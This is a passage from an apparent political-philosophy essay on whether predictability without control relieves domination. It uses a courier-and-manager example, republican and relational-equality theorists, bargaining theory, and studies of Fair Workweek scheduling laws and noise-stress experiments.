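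On Kolodny's account, a person can rank above another by having more power, by having more authority, meaning that people generally obey his orders, or by enjoying more unearned regard, such as courtesy and a readiness to serve his interests. Some of these inequalities are harmless. An inequality is less objectionable when it has what Kolodny calls tempering factors, such as being brief, easy to escape or limited to one setting, as a flight attendant's authority is. It is also less objectionable if the two people meet as equals in some other relationship.

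Few of these factors help Mara, whose dealings with Dan are long and hard to escape. Kolodny contrasts traffic laws, which let drivers choose their own destinations, with a dispatcher who tells them where to go and when to arrive. Dan has the dispatcher's kind of authority over Mara, as well as power over her pay.

### The mugger in the park

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reaches a similar position from within republicanism. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he could shoot, perhaps including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is no different from interference. Pettit narrows the first answer by requiring the mugger to be aware of his power over a particular person, but Gädeke thinks this doesn't solve the problem.

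She solves this by looking at the society outside the park. In a society of equals, the police will pursue the mugger whomever he robs, and he loses his advantage as soon as somebody arrives to stop him. He is a danger to everyone, but he doesn't dominate anyone, and a court that punishes him upholds his victim's equal standing. Suppose instead that people regard the mugging of women as normal. He can then rob a woman in front of witnesses and expect no consequences. He dominates the women he has noticed, including those he leaves alone, but not the men, although he could overpower them too. The bystanders and police officers who tolerate the muggings don't themselves dominate the women, but they help to give him his power.

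A woman who hides from a mugger behind a tree escapes him, but the norms that make her an acceptable victim still apply to her. Gädeke calls her position systemic domination. It can affect a woman who has no husband or male boss, because other people's everyday conduct still denies her an equal say in how they treat her.

Gädeke also uses the mugger to answer the likelihood theorists. Even the best institutions can only make opportunistic crime unlikely, not impossible. If an ordinary mugger dominated his victims, then protecting people from domination would amount to making interference unlikely, as Carter and Kramer believe. She avoids this conclusion by counting power as domination only when social norms and laws support it. Institutions can remove that support even if they can't stop every mugger.

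Her cases suggest that how predictable people are doesn't determine whether they dominate others, though her paper isn't about forecasting. An opportunistic mugger is hard to predict but dominates nobody, whereas a husband under traditional marriage law may be perfectly predictable and still dominate his wife. Dan is more like the husband, because his power comes with his job and his successor would inherit it.

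Kolodny replies that Gädeke has given an account of inferiority and called it domination. In one of her examples, a cab driver passes a black passenger and picks up a white person standing behind. The driver has no power to interfere with the passenger's choices, so interference explains little about the case. Kolodny also finds it hard to speak of domination when nobody in particular dominates. Icardi considers this an advantage of Gädeke's theory, since people can suffer from a hierarchy without being able to name a superior. But Kolodny can describe the cab case too, because on his account people can be inferior by having less power than others, as well as by being under their power. White passengers have a power to get cabs to stop that black passengers lack.

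### Gunslingers who are equally fast

The case of the equally fast gunslingers, which led Lovett to revise his theory, separates dependence from rank more clearly. Each gunslinger is at the mercy of the others, but none ranks above another. Schmidt, who devised the case, thinks the gunslingers dominate one another.

In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae argues that if equals can dominate each other, domination no longer has to involve lower status, servitude or pressure to ingratiate oneself. The concept would also fail to identify what seems wrong with a kindly master, and it would be harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable. He accepts that someone could revise the concept this far, but he considers these drawbacks too serious and would rather keep the requirement of unequal power.

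He is surely right about status, though perhaps less so about ingratiation. A gunslinger has every reason to stay on good terms with his neighbours, but they have the same reason to stay on good terms with him, so his friendliness needn't express a lower rank. The gunslinger would also badly want a reliable forecast of who was about to draw. It could save his life without changing his rank, because he already had no superior.

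However, arming two people equally doesn't always make them equal in rank. Gädeke points out that in a sexist society, giving a woman a gun would not remove the difference in standing between her and the mugger.

### What prediction can do to rank

None of these writers works out how prediction affects rank, so the argument from here on extends their views. A forecast by itself doesn't change whose orders count, who has more power or whom other people treat with more respect. In version 2, Mara can use her forecast to protect her pay by doing as Dan wants, but her place in the hierarchy stays the same.

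But a forecast can change how she feels about him, and on Kolodny's account this may matter. As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power subordinates someone only if it shows in the relationship. It can show when the stronger person exercises it, welcomes it or exploits it, for instance by accepting placating gifts. It can also show when the weaker person submits, which includes feeling anxious about how he might use his power and grateful when he doesn't.

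If Mara is certain in version 5 that Dan will never cut her shifts, her anxiety should disappear. She may still submit to him out of gratitude, but after some years she might take his restraint for granted. If she did, and Dan never took advantage of his power, little of the subordination that came from his control of her shifts would remain. So a perfect forecast might help to reduce inferiority, but only if combined with the right conduct and attitudes. Mara's position would still differ from that of the gentle giant's neighbours, because Dan would give her orders every day.

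In version 2, Dan's standing penalty is an exercise of power, so Mara can't escape subordination by becoming calm about it. A rule might do more to reduce her subordination. Kolodny argues that a boss's power is less objectionable if the position exists for impersonal reasons, such as efficient production that benefits everyone, and if the boss uses no more discretion than those reasons require. These conditions separate the office from the person who holds it. In version 3, if Sunday deliveries serve such reasons, Mara is subject mainly to the scheduling post and less to Dan himself.

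This could let her stop laughing at his jokes, since he can't cut her shifts for not laughing. But she has to know about the rule and trust the referee, or she will go on laughing to be safe. Public knowledge of the rule can therefore help free her from having to please him in a way that an accurate private forecast can't. Kolodny mentions predictability only in passing. He notes that when an official has to treat like cases alike, the next person knows what the decision in her case will be.

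Some rules would make matters worse. Suppose the rule required Sunday work only from couriers who lived in one part of town. They could plan their year, and the referee could enforce the rule without favouritism, but everyone at the depot would see from the posted notice that these couriers counted for less. If the practice had remained Dan's private habit, a fairer manager could have dropped it. The rank view can therefore condemn Jim Crow even if it was perfectly administered and no official abused his discretion.

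In version 4, the couriers can amend the rule, and the rank view can explain why an equal vote matters even when its influence is tiny. Simpson doubted that having one vote among many gives anybody control. Kolodny, whose argument Pettit quotes, thinks an equal vote matters because nobody else has more influence, so Mara can't point to any individual and say that the decision places her below that person. But his formal test counts two people's influence as equal if their votes would be equally likely to be decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Couriers with children could lose every vote to those without and still pass this test. Kolodny admits that the assumption is unrealistic, and he leaves open whether avoiding inferiority requires equal influence at all.

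### Pettit's reply

In his 2026 paper, Pettit concedes that the two theories start from the same concerns and examples, above all slavery and caste. He also agrees that a state or a firm can't rank above a person, since only individuals can be one another's superiors. But he holds that slavery is wrong for many reasons, so he sees no ground for Kolodny's claim that rank explains its wrongness better than power does. He thinks the two sides have identified different ideals, each with its own attractions.

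Pettit rejects Kolodny's claim that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer mainly to inferiority. He says that a master is someone with power over another person, and that the master ranks higher because people know he has this power. The slave's main complaint is surely about the power. Pettit answers the charge of possibilism with his distinction between a power that someone already has and one that might arise.

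Kolodny extended Simpson's argument about the people's power over the state. If the people can restrain the state, they can harm any citizen by lifting the restraint and letting the state attack him. Pettit answers that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting in elections, and have no plan for lifting the restraint together. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't enable them to attack cyclists or abandon the rules together. This answer is more convincing for millions of drivers than for forty couriers. In version 4 the vote itself is a ready-made plan, and a majority could use it to give Mara the worst Sundays.

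Pettit and Kolodny still disagree about the remedy. Pettit uses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, to argue that Kolodny's ideal depends heavily on people's attitudes. If Nora's problem is subordination, Pettit argues, Torvald's complete goodwill towards her would solve it, even if the law still gave him power over her. Nora could also end the subordination herself by refusing to defer, so she might be partly to blame if she didn't. Pettit thinks only a change in the law can end Torvald's domination, and that it would do so even if neither of them noticed the difference.

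Pettit's argument works best for Torvald's direct power over Nora. Kolodny also counts the power a person has compared with others. In the play, a wife can't borrow money without her husband's consent, so a lender would treat Nora and Torvald differently however kind Torvald was. This gives Kolodny his own reason to want the law changed, but a new law might not be enough for him. A referee could stop Dan from cutting Mara's shifts, which would end his domination of her in that respect, but people at the depot might go on treating couriers as inferiors.

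## Who gains control when a powerful actor's responses can be foreseen

Mara still ranks below Dan when she can predict what he will do, but her forecast can change how much he gains from his rank. In version 2, Dan punishes every refusal by cutting her shifts. Mara foresees this, so she works her Sundays and keeps her pay, and Dan gets the Sundays covered without having to punish her. Both gain something from her forecast, and it isn't obvious which of them now has more control over the other.

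### Influence that leaves no trace

The political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937) argued in *Constitutional Government and Politics* that influence is hard to see because the person subject to it foresees how someone else will react and changes his plans before there is anything to react to. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

Friedrich's main example concerns Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked privately how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thinks Crowe forgot that officials asked almost every day how Parliament and the public would take each move, and avoided the moves they expected to cause trouble. Friedrich sees the same influence before the First World War, when Lord Grey hesitated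 to say that Britain would fight beside France and Russia because he expected the Liberal public to react so badly that the cabinet would have to resign.

Friedrich therefore advises anyone studying power who finds even one decision that a group reversed to suspect that the group also influences many decisions that nobody had to reverse. Suppose Dan cut Mara's shifts once, in her first month, and she has worked every Sunday for the five years since. Her pay slips would show a single cut, and someone using Crowe's method of counting would conclude that Dan hardly influences her.

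In Friedrich's examples, officials, a foreign secretary and a king anticipate and adjust to the reactions of voters and a courtesan, who don't hold high office. So the rule gives influence to whoever others have to take into account, not to the powerful as such. At the depot this is usually Dan, because Mara has to think about his reaction every week and he seldom has to think about hers.

### What Dan's threat needs in order to work

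In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) explain why the ability to punish someone doesn't by itself give power over him. They imagine a sentry who shouts at a stranger to halt or be shot. If the stranger is deaf or knows no English, the sentry has no power over him, because the stranger doesn't know what he is being told to do. For the sentry to have power, the stranger must also regard the penalty as a loss, mind it more than he minds obeying, and believe that the sentry will shoot.

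Assigning numbers to Mara's case shows how these conditions work together. Suppose she values a free Sunday at 60 and her shifts at 200, on the same scale. If she refuses to work the Sunday, she gains 60 for certain, but her expected loss is 200 times the increase in the chance that her shifts are cut. She will therefore work the Sunday if refusing raises that chance by more than 0.3, since 0.3 × 200 = 60.

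| What Dan does | Chance of a cut if she works | Chance of a cut if she refuses | Expected cost of refusing | Her best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts at random (version 1) | 20% | 20% | 0 | Refuse |
| Punishes one refusal in five | 0% | 20% | 40 | Refuse |
| Punishes half of all refusals | 0% | 50% | 100 | Work |
| Punishes every refusal (version 2) | 0% | 100% | 200 | Work |
| Punishes every refusal, but often cuts her shifts anyway | 80% | 100% | 40 | Refuse |

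Random cuts give Mara no reason to obey, so in version 1 she takes every Sunday off. The Sunday is worth 60 to her, and the risk of a cut costs her 40 whatever she does, so on average she is 20 better off than in a week when she works Sunday and keeps her pay. In version 2 she works every Sunday, giving up that 20 for a secure income. Dan goes from having no courier on Sundays to having one every week, and he no longer has to cut Mara's pay.

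Bachrach and Baratz regard using a penalty as an admission of defeat. When President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 for airing his disagreements in public, he showed that he had failed to make MacArthur comply. Using a penalty can also weaken it. A child who loses a favourite toy for misbehaving may find that he can bear the loss, and misbehave again. If Mara lost a week's shifts and found that she could borrow from her sister and enjoy the time off, she might put the loss at 50 from then on, and Dan's threat would no longer work. Dan avoids that risk as long as she obeys.

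Dan can get Mara's Sundays without punishing every refusal, but punishing every one lets him demand more. His demands must cost her less than 200 multiplied by the amount that refusing raises the chance of a cut. If he punishes half of all refusals, his demands can cost her up to 100 a week. If he punishes every refusal, they can cost her up to 200, so he can take her Sundays and still demand another 140 in early starts or personal errands. Mara will still refuse when a Sunday matters enough to her, as it might if her brother were getting married that day.

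The last row of the table shows a different limit on Dan's power. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling points out that a threat needs a matching assurance, because the victim must see that the harm depends on his own behaviour and that complying will spare him. If Dan punished every refusal but also cut Mara's shifts in most of the weeks when she worked, he would harm her far more without getting her to work Sundays. He can benefit from her forecast only if she can reliably predict both that refusing will bring punishment and that working will spare her.

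This gives Dan a selfish reason to want the rule and the referee in version 3. In version 2, Mara may suspect that he won't carry out his threat, since cutting her shifts would leave him short of a courier and couldn't bring back the Sunday. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work however much it would hurt the person making it, so long as the other side believes it. One way to be believed is to give up the freedom to relent, since "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling later quoted that passage in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* as his first statement of the idea of commitment. The referee makes both Dan's threat and his assurance believable by binding him to punish Mara if she refuses and to leave her alone if she works.

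Lovett can accept this result because his account is about how arbitrary a power is, and a power can be effective without being arbitrary. But the result means that the same referee who protects Mara from Dan's moods can also increase the firm's control over her Sundays.

Since Mara acts on what she believes, Dan could gain even from a mistaken forecast. Bachrach and Baratz mention cases of "misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants and later learns that the other never meant to punish him. In version 5, a new courier who had heard stories about the previous manager might work every Sunday for Dan, even though he had never threatened her and wouldn't have minded if she refused. The mistake could last for years if nobody tested it, though a single refusal might expose it.

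### Complaints that nobody makes

Dan's threat can also affect what people at the depot are willing to discuss. Bachrach and Baratz take an example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they kept quiet and made no requests that anyone could turn down.

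Bachrach and Baratz call this nondecision-making. Prevailing values, accepted procedures and the existing distribution of power keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. Bachrach and Baratz add that the leaders of Springdale may have sustained this without being aware of it. Dan might be unaware too. If every courier expected trouble for raising the Sunday rule, nobody would raise it, and he could truthfully tell head office that he had received no complaints.

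But fear of one cut probably wouldn't be enough to silence Mara. In version 4, where the couriers can amend the rule, a year of free Sundays would be worth 3,120 to her. Even if Dan found a way to take away a week of her shifts for proposing the change, proposing it would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-fifteen chance of passing. She might still wait for another courier to propose it and take the punishment, and the others might be waiting for her. The silence is more likely to last if people also think that speaking up is hopeless. Springdale's tradition of unanimity would have made it seem hopeless, since one determined opponent could have blocked anything the administrators proposed.

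A sceptic can object that silence proves nothing, because people who are content don't complain either. Bachrach and Baratz reply that a researcher can't observe a decision that never happened but can observe the grievance and the values and procedures that hold it back. The researcher has to infer people's reasons from what they do, as courts infer intent, and Bachrach and Baratz concede that this makes their approach harder to use than one that studies only decisions. At Mara's depot, then, the lack of complaints is evidence of Dan's power only if some couriers have complaints they would make if they thought it safe.

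### When Mara doesn't know where the line is

Dan gains a lot from Mara's forecast, but whether she would be better off if he were harder to predict depends on what she can't predict. She can ignore the random cuts in version 1 when she decides about Sundays, because they have nothing to do with her conduct. But if she knows that Dan punishes something and isn't sure where he draws the line, the uncertainty can make her more obedient.

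Suppose Dan also punishes lateness. Each minute is worth 10 to Mara, who has a child to take to school, and a cut still costs her 200. She can't be more than 20 minutes late, because the depot then gives her parcels to someone else. If she knows that Dan cuts shifts only for lateness above 10 minutes, she arrives exactly 10 minutes late and gains 100.

If she knows only that the line lies somewhere between 5 and 15 minutes, with every point equally likely, she can safely be 5 minutes late. Each further minute is worth 10 to her but raises the chance of a cut by 10 percentage points, an average loss of 20. She therefore stops at 5 minutes and gains only 50. If she arrived 10 minutes late, as she did when she knew the line, she would gain 100 from the extra time and lose an average of 100 from the possible cut.

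| | Her best lateness | What she gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line known to be at 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 |
| Line anywhere from 5 to 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 |

The limit is the same on average, but Mara now arrives 5 minutes earlier. Dan could have got the same result by announcing a 5-minute limit, but then he would have had to defend it. A vague limit makes her just as punctual, and he can still excuse a favourite who turns up 12 minutes late.

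In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analyse the same problem for legal standards such as "reasonable" care. Uncertainty weakens people's incentive to comply because they may get away with a violation, but it also strengthens that incentive because each additional bit of care makes punishment less likely. The second effect can be larger, so people take more care than the law is meant to require, even when a court is as likely to set the standard too low as too high.

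A moderately vague line makes Mara more careful than the average line requires, but a very vague one makes her less careful. If the line could lie anywhere from 0 to 30 minutes, each extra minute of lateness would raise the chance of a cut by only a thirtieth. That minute would cost her less than 7 on average and gain her 10, so she would come the full 20 minutes late. A known line at 15 minutes, the average of that range, would keep her to 15.

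Calfee and Craswell trace over-compliance to the sudden jump in the penalty at the line. They find that people who don't mind risk have no reason to over-comply if the penalty starts at zero there and grows only with the additional harm. Suppose that the line again lies between 5 and 15 minutes, but Dan docks Mara 10 for each minute beyond it and no longer cuts her shifts. She has no reason to stop before 15 minutes, because until then another minute costs her less than 10 on average, and it is worth 10 to her. If he docks her 20 a minute, she stops at 10 minutes, where she has an even chance of having crossed the line and another minute costs her 10 on average. This agrees with Calfee and Craswell's formula, which divides such a penalty by the chance of punishment.

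Vagueness therefore helps Dan most when Mara is sure that crossing the line will bring a heavy punishment but is moderately unsure where the line is. Calfee and Craswell also show that people who dislike risk have a stronger incentive to over-comply. Mara can't easily do without a week's pay, and she wouldn't know the exact odds of losing it. If she merely suspected the line might be lower than 5 minutes, she would probably come on time. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect when a vague law causes it, as when a newspaper drops a lawful story because its editors can't tell whether a court would punish them for it.

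People in this position will give something up for clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and are willing to accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. Mara should do the same, because a known limit of 7 minutes would gain her 70 instead of 50, even though it is stricter than the average of Dan's vague one.

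According to a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of Baker and Raskolnikov's paper, greater uncertainty about law or facts harms firms when enforcement is targeted, that is, when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. Dan's punishment of lateness is targeted in this sense, but his random cuts in version 1 aren't. These cuts worry Mara and cost her money, but she can't learn from them how to behave.

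### Whether steering Dan amounts to controlling him

Arguably, Mara also gains control in version 2, because she decides each week whether Dan will cut her shifts. He reliably cuts them if she refuses to work the Sunday and leaves them alone if she works it. She had no such influence in version 1. She could even use this influence to get a whole week off, unpaid, for her brother's wedding by refusing the Sunday.

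Mara steers Dan in the sense that she chooses which of his settled responses to trigger, but she doesn't control him, because his policy doesn't change with her wishes. If a free Sunday came to be worth 150 to her instead of 60, his policy would stay the same and she would still work that day. Her conduct does change with his wishes, over a wide range. If he decided he needed her on Saturdays instead, he could change the policy, and she would work Saturdays as long as a free Saturday was worth less than 200 to her.

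Pettit requires that control give a power a direction the subject accepts, and Mara's ability to predict Dan's responses doesn't do this. Dan has taken away her option of refusing Sunday work without losing pay, and next month he could take away another. Predicting his responses better helps her choose among the outcomes he has left her, but it doesn't let her add to them.

Steering is common and often harmless. A customer who puts money on a baker's counter can predict that he will hand over a loaf, though she had no part in setting the price. She doesn't control him, and he doesn't control her either, because she can keep her money and be no worse off, or go to another shop. Mara, by contrast, would lose a week's pay and can't easily find another job.

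Regular obedience also doesn't always show who is in control. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that most of its members will like. Congress passes all of them, but this is little evidence of his power, because he has fitted his requests to what Congress will accept. Dan might do the same. If he knows that Mara would give up any amount of pay to watch her daughter's football finals, he may not ask for those Sundays. He will then get every Sunday he asks for, even though he is the one adjusting to her on those weekends.

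### When the weaker side exploits a predictable ruler

The strongest counterexamples to the idea that predictability serves the powerful are cases in which weaker people learn what a ruler won't do. Bachrach and Baratz describe Indians who sat down on railway tracks in defiance of the British. The protesters knew that the British valued human life above obedience to their orders, so they could disobey and expect the trains to stop. Pedestrians who cross a busy street against the lights rely on drivers in a similar way, although a collision would hurt them far more than the driver.

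Bachrach and Baratz also quote a journalist's account of how President de Gaulle of France played a "judo trick" on the United States in the early 1960s. He wanted to build a European bloc without the Americans, and he could do so under the protection of American nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration's only real threat was to withdraw that protection, which would have been disastrous for both the United States and Europe. The administration didn't seriously consider withdrawing it, so de Gaulle could proceed.

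Mara might find a similar limit on Dan. Suppose he never cuts anyone's shifts in December because he has nobody else to deliver the Christmas parcels. Refusing to work on Sundays that month then doesn't add to her risk, so she can take them all off. She could also ask for higher pay in December, knowing that Dan needs her. She can now use her forecast to get something from Dan that he would rather not give, as well as to avoid a penalty.

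Weaker people can occasionally exploit a predictable punishment too. In another of Bachrach and Baratz's cases, a man who wants to die deliberately ignores the sentry's order, and the sentry shoots him. They conclude that the man, not the sentry, exercised power, because the sentry would have faced disgrace and prison for failing in his duty. The sentry couldn't choose a different response when he saw what the man was doing, but Dan can in version 2. If he learned that Mara had refused to work a Sunday to get a week off for the wedding, he could keep her on the rota that week and cut her shifts the week after. In version 3 the rule obliges him to give her the week off, so her plan would work.

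The weaker side can also use commitment in Schelling's sense. He wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because someone who can't give way leaves the other side to decide what happens. Mara could sign a binding contract for a second job on Sundays. If Dan knew that she would refuse Sunday shifts whatever he did, cutting her shifts for the week wouldn't get her to work Sundays and would leave him a courier short. But as Bachrach and Baratz note, punishing one person can make threats against others more credible, so Dan might cut Mara's shifts every week to discourage other couriers from signing similar contracts. Her commitment would be much stronger if all the couriers made it together.

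The weaker side's advantage in these cases lasts only as long as the stronger side's limit does. The protesters on the tracks staked their lives on the British continuing to value life as they had before. If Dan trains two spare couriers in November, Mara loses her free Sundays in December. If his limit is only a reluctance to upset people before Christmas, he can set it aside whenever he likes. She is better off if the limit comes from something he can't change, such as a law against penalising refusals or a town-wide shortage of couriers.

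Dan therefore gains some control when Mara can foresee penalties that depend on her conduct and that he is free to revise. She gains some when she can foresee what he is unable to do, provided he can't remove the obstacle once he sees her relying on it. A calculating manager would try to give her only the first kind of knowledge, by posting the penalty for refusing a Sunday on the noticeboard and keeping secret how few couriers he had for December.

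## What studies show about predictability without control

So far Mara has lost only Sundays and pay to Dan, but republicans think that living under his power harms her in other ways too. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit lists three harms of domination. Mara is uncertain what will happen to her. She has to plan her conduct around Dan's moods, which Pettit calls strategic deference. She also feels her subordination, because she and everyone around her know that he could interfere. Lovett claims that public rules ease the uncertainty and the need for deference, even rules as one-sided as the code that the ruling group in his example writes for itself.

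These are claims about how people live, so researchers can test them. An ideal test would make a powerful person predictable, change nothing else, and measure which harms decreased. Uncertainty should fall almost by definition, but the effect on deference is harder to predict. In version 2, Mara knows exactly what Dan punishes, so she can relax about everything else, but she also gives way on Sundays every time. Real workplaces seldom allow such a test, so the nearest evidence comes from laws that make employers announce schedules in advance and from laboratory experiments.

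### Two weeks' notice in Seattle

In 2017 Seattle began requiring large retail and restaurant chains to give hourly workers their schedules two weeks ahead and to pay them extra for later changes. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, treated the law as a natural experiment. They recruited workers at the chains through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and surveyed 754 Seattle workers before the law took effect, 747 a year after and 441 in the second year.

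The researchers' comparison group was workers at the same companies in 24 other large metropolitan areas, 5,394 of whom answered the first survey. The researchers subtracted the change in those areas from the change in Seattle to avoid crediting the law with a national trend. For example, the share of workers reporting unpaid last-minute changes fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 in the other areas, so the law's estimated effect was a 13-point reduction.

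| Outcome | Seattle before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two weeks' notice | 43% | +11 points |
| Last-minute changes without pay | 70% | −13 points |
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 points |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 points |
| At least one material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 60% | −10 points |
| Psychological distress | 30% | No significant effect |

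The sleep result fits the idea that uncertainty is harmful in itself. The distress result is harder to explain. Workers counted as distressed if they often felt sad, nervous, restless, hopeless or worthless, or felt that everything was an effort. Feeling worthless or hopeless is closer to what Pettit means by a sense of subordination than sleeping badly is, so perhaps the law relieved the uncertainty without reducing the subordination. But those questions weren't designed to measure subordination, and a survey of this size could miss a modest effect.

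Harknett and colleagues also estimated that if employers eliminated unpredictable scheduling altogether, the share of workers sleeping well would rise from 31% to 80%, and the share in hardship would fall from 64% to 19%. These estimates deserve much less weight because they extrapolate from a change one-sixth as large. Of the six kinds of unpredictability the survey asked about, the average worker experienced about 2.8, and the law reduced that number by only 0.5.

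A bigger problem here is that the law did more than improve workers' forecasts. The extra pay for late changes constrains managers by making them worse off if they alter a shift, and the money itself may explain some of the fall in hardship. Workers also gained a little control, since those in Seattle may decline a shift that starts too soon after their last one (Schneider, Bruey and Harknett, 2026, *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*). A trial at the clothing retailer Gap, which Harknett and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. Researchers randomly assigned some stores to a programme of steadier scheduling, and employees there slept better. But their schedules had become more consistent as well as more predictable, and they had more control over them, so any of these changes could have helped.

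Managers in Seattle still decide who works when. If Dan ran a shop there, the notice requirement alone wouldn't stop him from giving Mara one shift a week for a month after she refused a Sunday, as long as he posted the schedule two weeks ahead. She would have a better unconditional forecast of her hours, but he could still punish her. Since 2021, New York has limited that power over fast-food workers by barring employers from cutting a worker's regular hours by more than 15% unless she agrees or they have a genuine economic reason. A rule like this would protect Mara better than any amount of notice, because Dan's threat depends on being able to cut her shifts for any reason he likes.

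### Whether later studies agree

About ten American jurisdictions now have scheduling laws. In *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) studied five of them using surveys of 87,123 workers between 2017 and 2023. The laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 percentage points, from 45%, and reduced last-minute changes to shift times by about 7 points. They had no detectable effect on cancelled shifts, on-call shifts or weekly hours. The gain in notice ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York. The researchers tentatively attribute this difference to New York's stronger enforcement.

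There is much less evidence on whether scheduling laws improve workers' wellbeing. Schneider, Bruey and Harknett reviewed nine studies and found only two that measured it. One was a study of Seattle's law that Schneider and Harknett had written with Irwin. In the other, Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley followed 78 working parents in Emeryville, a small Californian city. Both studies found better sleep after the laws took effect, but no clear change in distress or mood. This fits the idea that advance notice relieves one of the harms Pettit attributes to domination and leaves others in place, though two studies can't establish it.

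Kwon and Raman's study, also in the review, distinguishes advance notice of schedules from their regularity. They examined the shift records of three retail chains in Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Workers got their schedules 35% earlier in Chicago and 6% earlier in the other two cities, but their days and start times varied as much from week to week as before. Shift records can't show whether the workers slept any better.

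*Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work* (Yelowitz, 2022) is the main dissenting study. Using government survey data on 6,912 workers in retail, hotels and restaurants, Yelowitz estimates that four laws raised the share working part-time by 9.2 percentage points, and that 6.3 of those points came from people who wanted full-time work. He argues that managers who must pay for late changes schedule fewer people when demand is uncertain. If he is right, some workers got more predictable schedules but fewer hours.

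Yelowitz's data show where people live rather than where they work, so Schneider and colleagues doubt that he could tell which workers the laws covered. They estimate that weekly hours fell by about 0.4, which they can't distinguish from no change. Yelowitz, who thanks the Employment Policies Institute for its support, replies in effect that his result grows to 10.3 points when he leaves out people who live on the edges of the affected cities. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) found no effect on employment in New York's fast-food sector. A large loss of hours looks unlikely on this evidence, although one study of Oregon found signs that women lost work while men gained it.

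Poor enforcement may be the more serious problem. Two years after Seattle's law took effect, more than 40% of the workers it covered still got less than two weeks' notice. Schneider and colleagues explain that most agencies act only on complaints, so a worker has to know her rights and feel secure enough to report her employer. Workers who defer to their managers are unlikely to do that, so the need for deference can weaken the rules meant to reduce uncertainty.

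Yelowitz cites a field experiment in which Mas and Pallais (2017) found that workers would give up 20% of their wages to avoid having an employer set their schedule at a week's notice. This was largely because they disliked working evenings and weekends. If Mara is like them, she mostly objects to working on Sunday, and earlier notice would address the smaller part of her complaint.

### Loud noise and a button

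In a laboratory, researchers can make something unpleasant more predictable without giving people any control over it, and vice versa. The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer did both in the experiments they describe in *Urban Stress* (1972).

In one experiment, volunteers did simple tasks while a loudspeaker played bursts of very loud noise, either at regular intervals or at random. Both groups got used to the noise and did the tasks reasonably well. Afterwards, in a quiet room, people who had heard random bursts gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, and they missed more mistakes when proofreading. Neither group could control the noise, so predictability alone had reduced its aftereffects.

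In another experiment, Glass and Singer played random bursts of noise to everyone but gave some people a button to stop it. They asked these people not to use the button unless they had to, and most didn't. Those people heard the same noise as the people without a button, but afterwards they persisted longer with the puzzles and proofread more accurately.

Sheldon Cohen's review *Aftereffects of Stress on Human Performance and Social Behavior* (1980) found similar aftereffects from other kinds of stress, including electric shocks and crowding. He concluded that more predictability or more control could reduce these aftereffects.

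The regular bursts support Lovett's claim about uncertainty and suggest that even a forecast without a rule has some value. The button supports Pettit's belief that being able to stop interference matters even to people who never do so. But the volunteers benefited because they believed they could stop the noise, so a disconnected button would presumably have worked as well until somebody pressed it. Dan could exploit this by setting up a complaints box that he never opens. The couriers might sleep better for a while, but they would have no more control than before.

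The experiments also leave out deference, because participants can't gain a loudspeaker's favor. Mara has to consider what Dan will think of her, and she may have to study him closely to predict what he will do.

### Studying the boss and paying to decide

The psychologist Susan Fiske argues in *Controlling Other People* (1993) that people pay attention to those who control what happens to them, since this may help them predict and perhaps influence it. *Outcome Dependency and Attention to Inconsistent Information* (1984), which she wrote with Ralph Erber, describes an experiment that illustrates this. Students expected to work with a partner, and some could win a prize only if the two did well together, while others could win on their own. They all first read comments about the partner. Those who depended on the partner spent longer on comments that contradicted what they had been led to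 expect.

Those are the comments most likely to correct a mistaken forecast. If Mara behaves in the same way, she can predict Dan partly because she does work that he doesn't have to do. She knows which football team he supports and how he behaves after it loses, while he may not know that she has a daughter. An enforced rule could spare her some of this work, because Dan's mood would no longer affect her shifts. If he were only following a habit, she would still have to watch for signs that it was about to change. The experiment can't confirm all this, because it involved students who would meet briefly and who needed each other's help. It therefore tested dependence between near-equals rather than a worker's dependence on a boss.

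In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to measure what people lose when someone else decides, even if they lose no money. They paired volunteers and let one member of each pair either make a decision that affected both people's earnings or hand it to the other. They then worked out the terms on which each person would be just willing to hand it over. Later they turned the two options, keeping the decision and handing it over, into lotteries with the same possible payments and odds but nobody making a decision, and asked the same people how much each lottery was worth to them.

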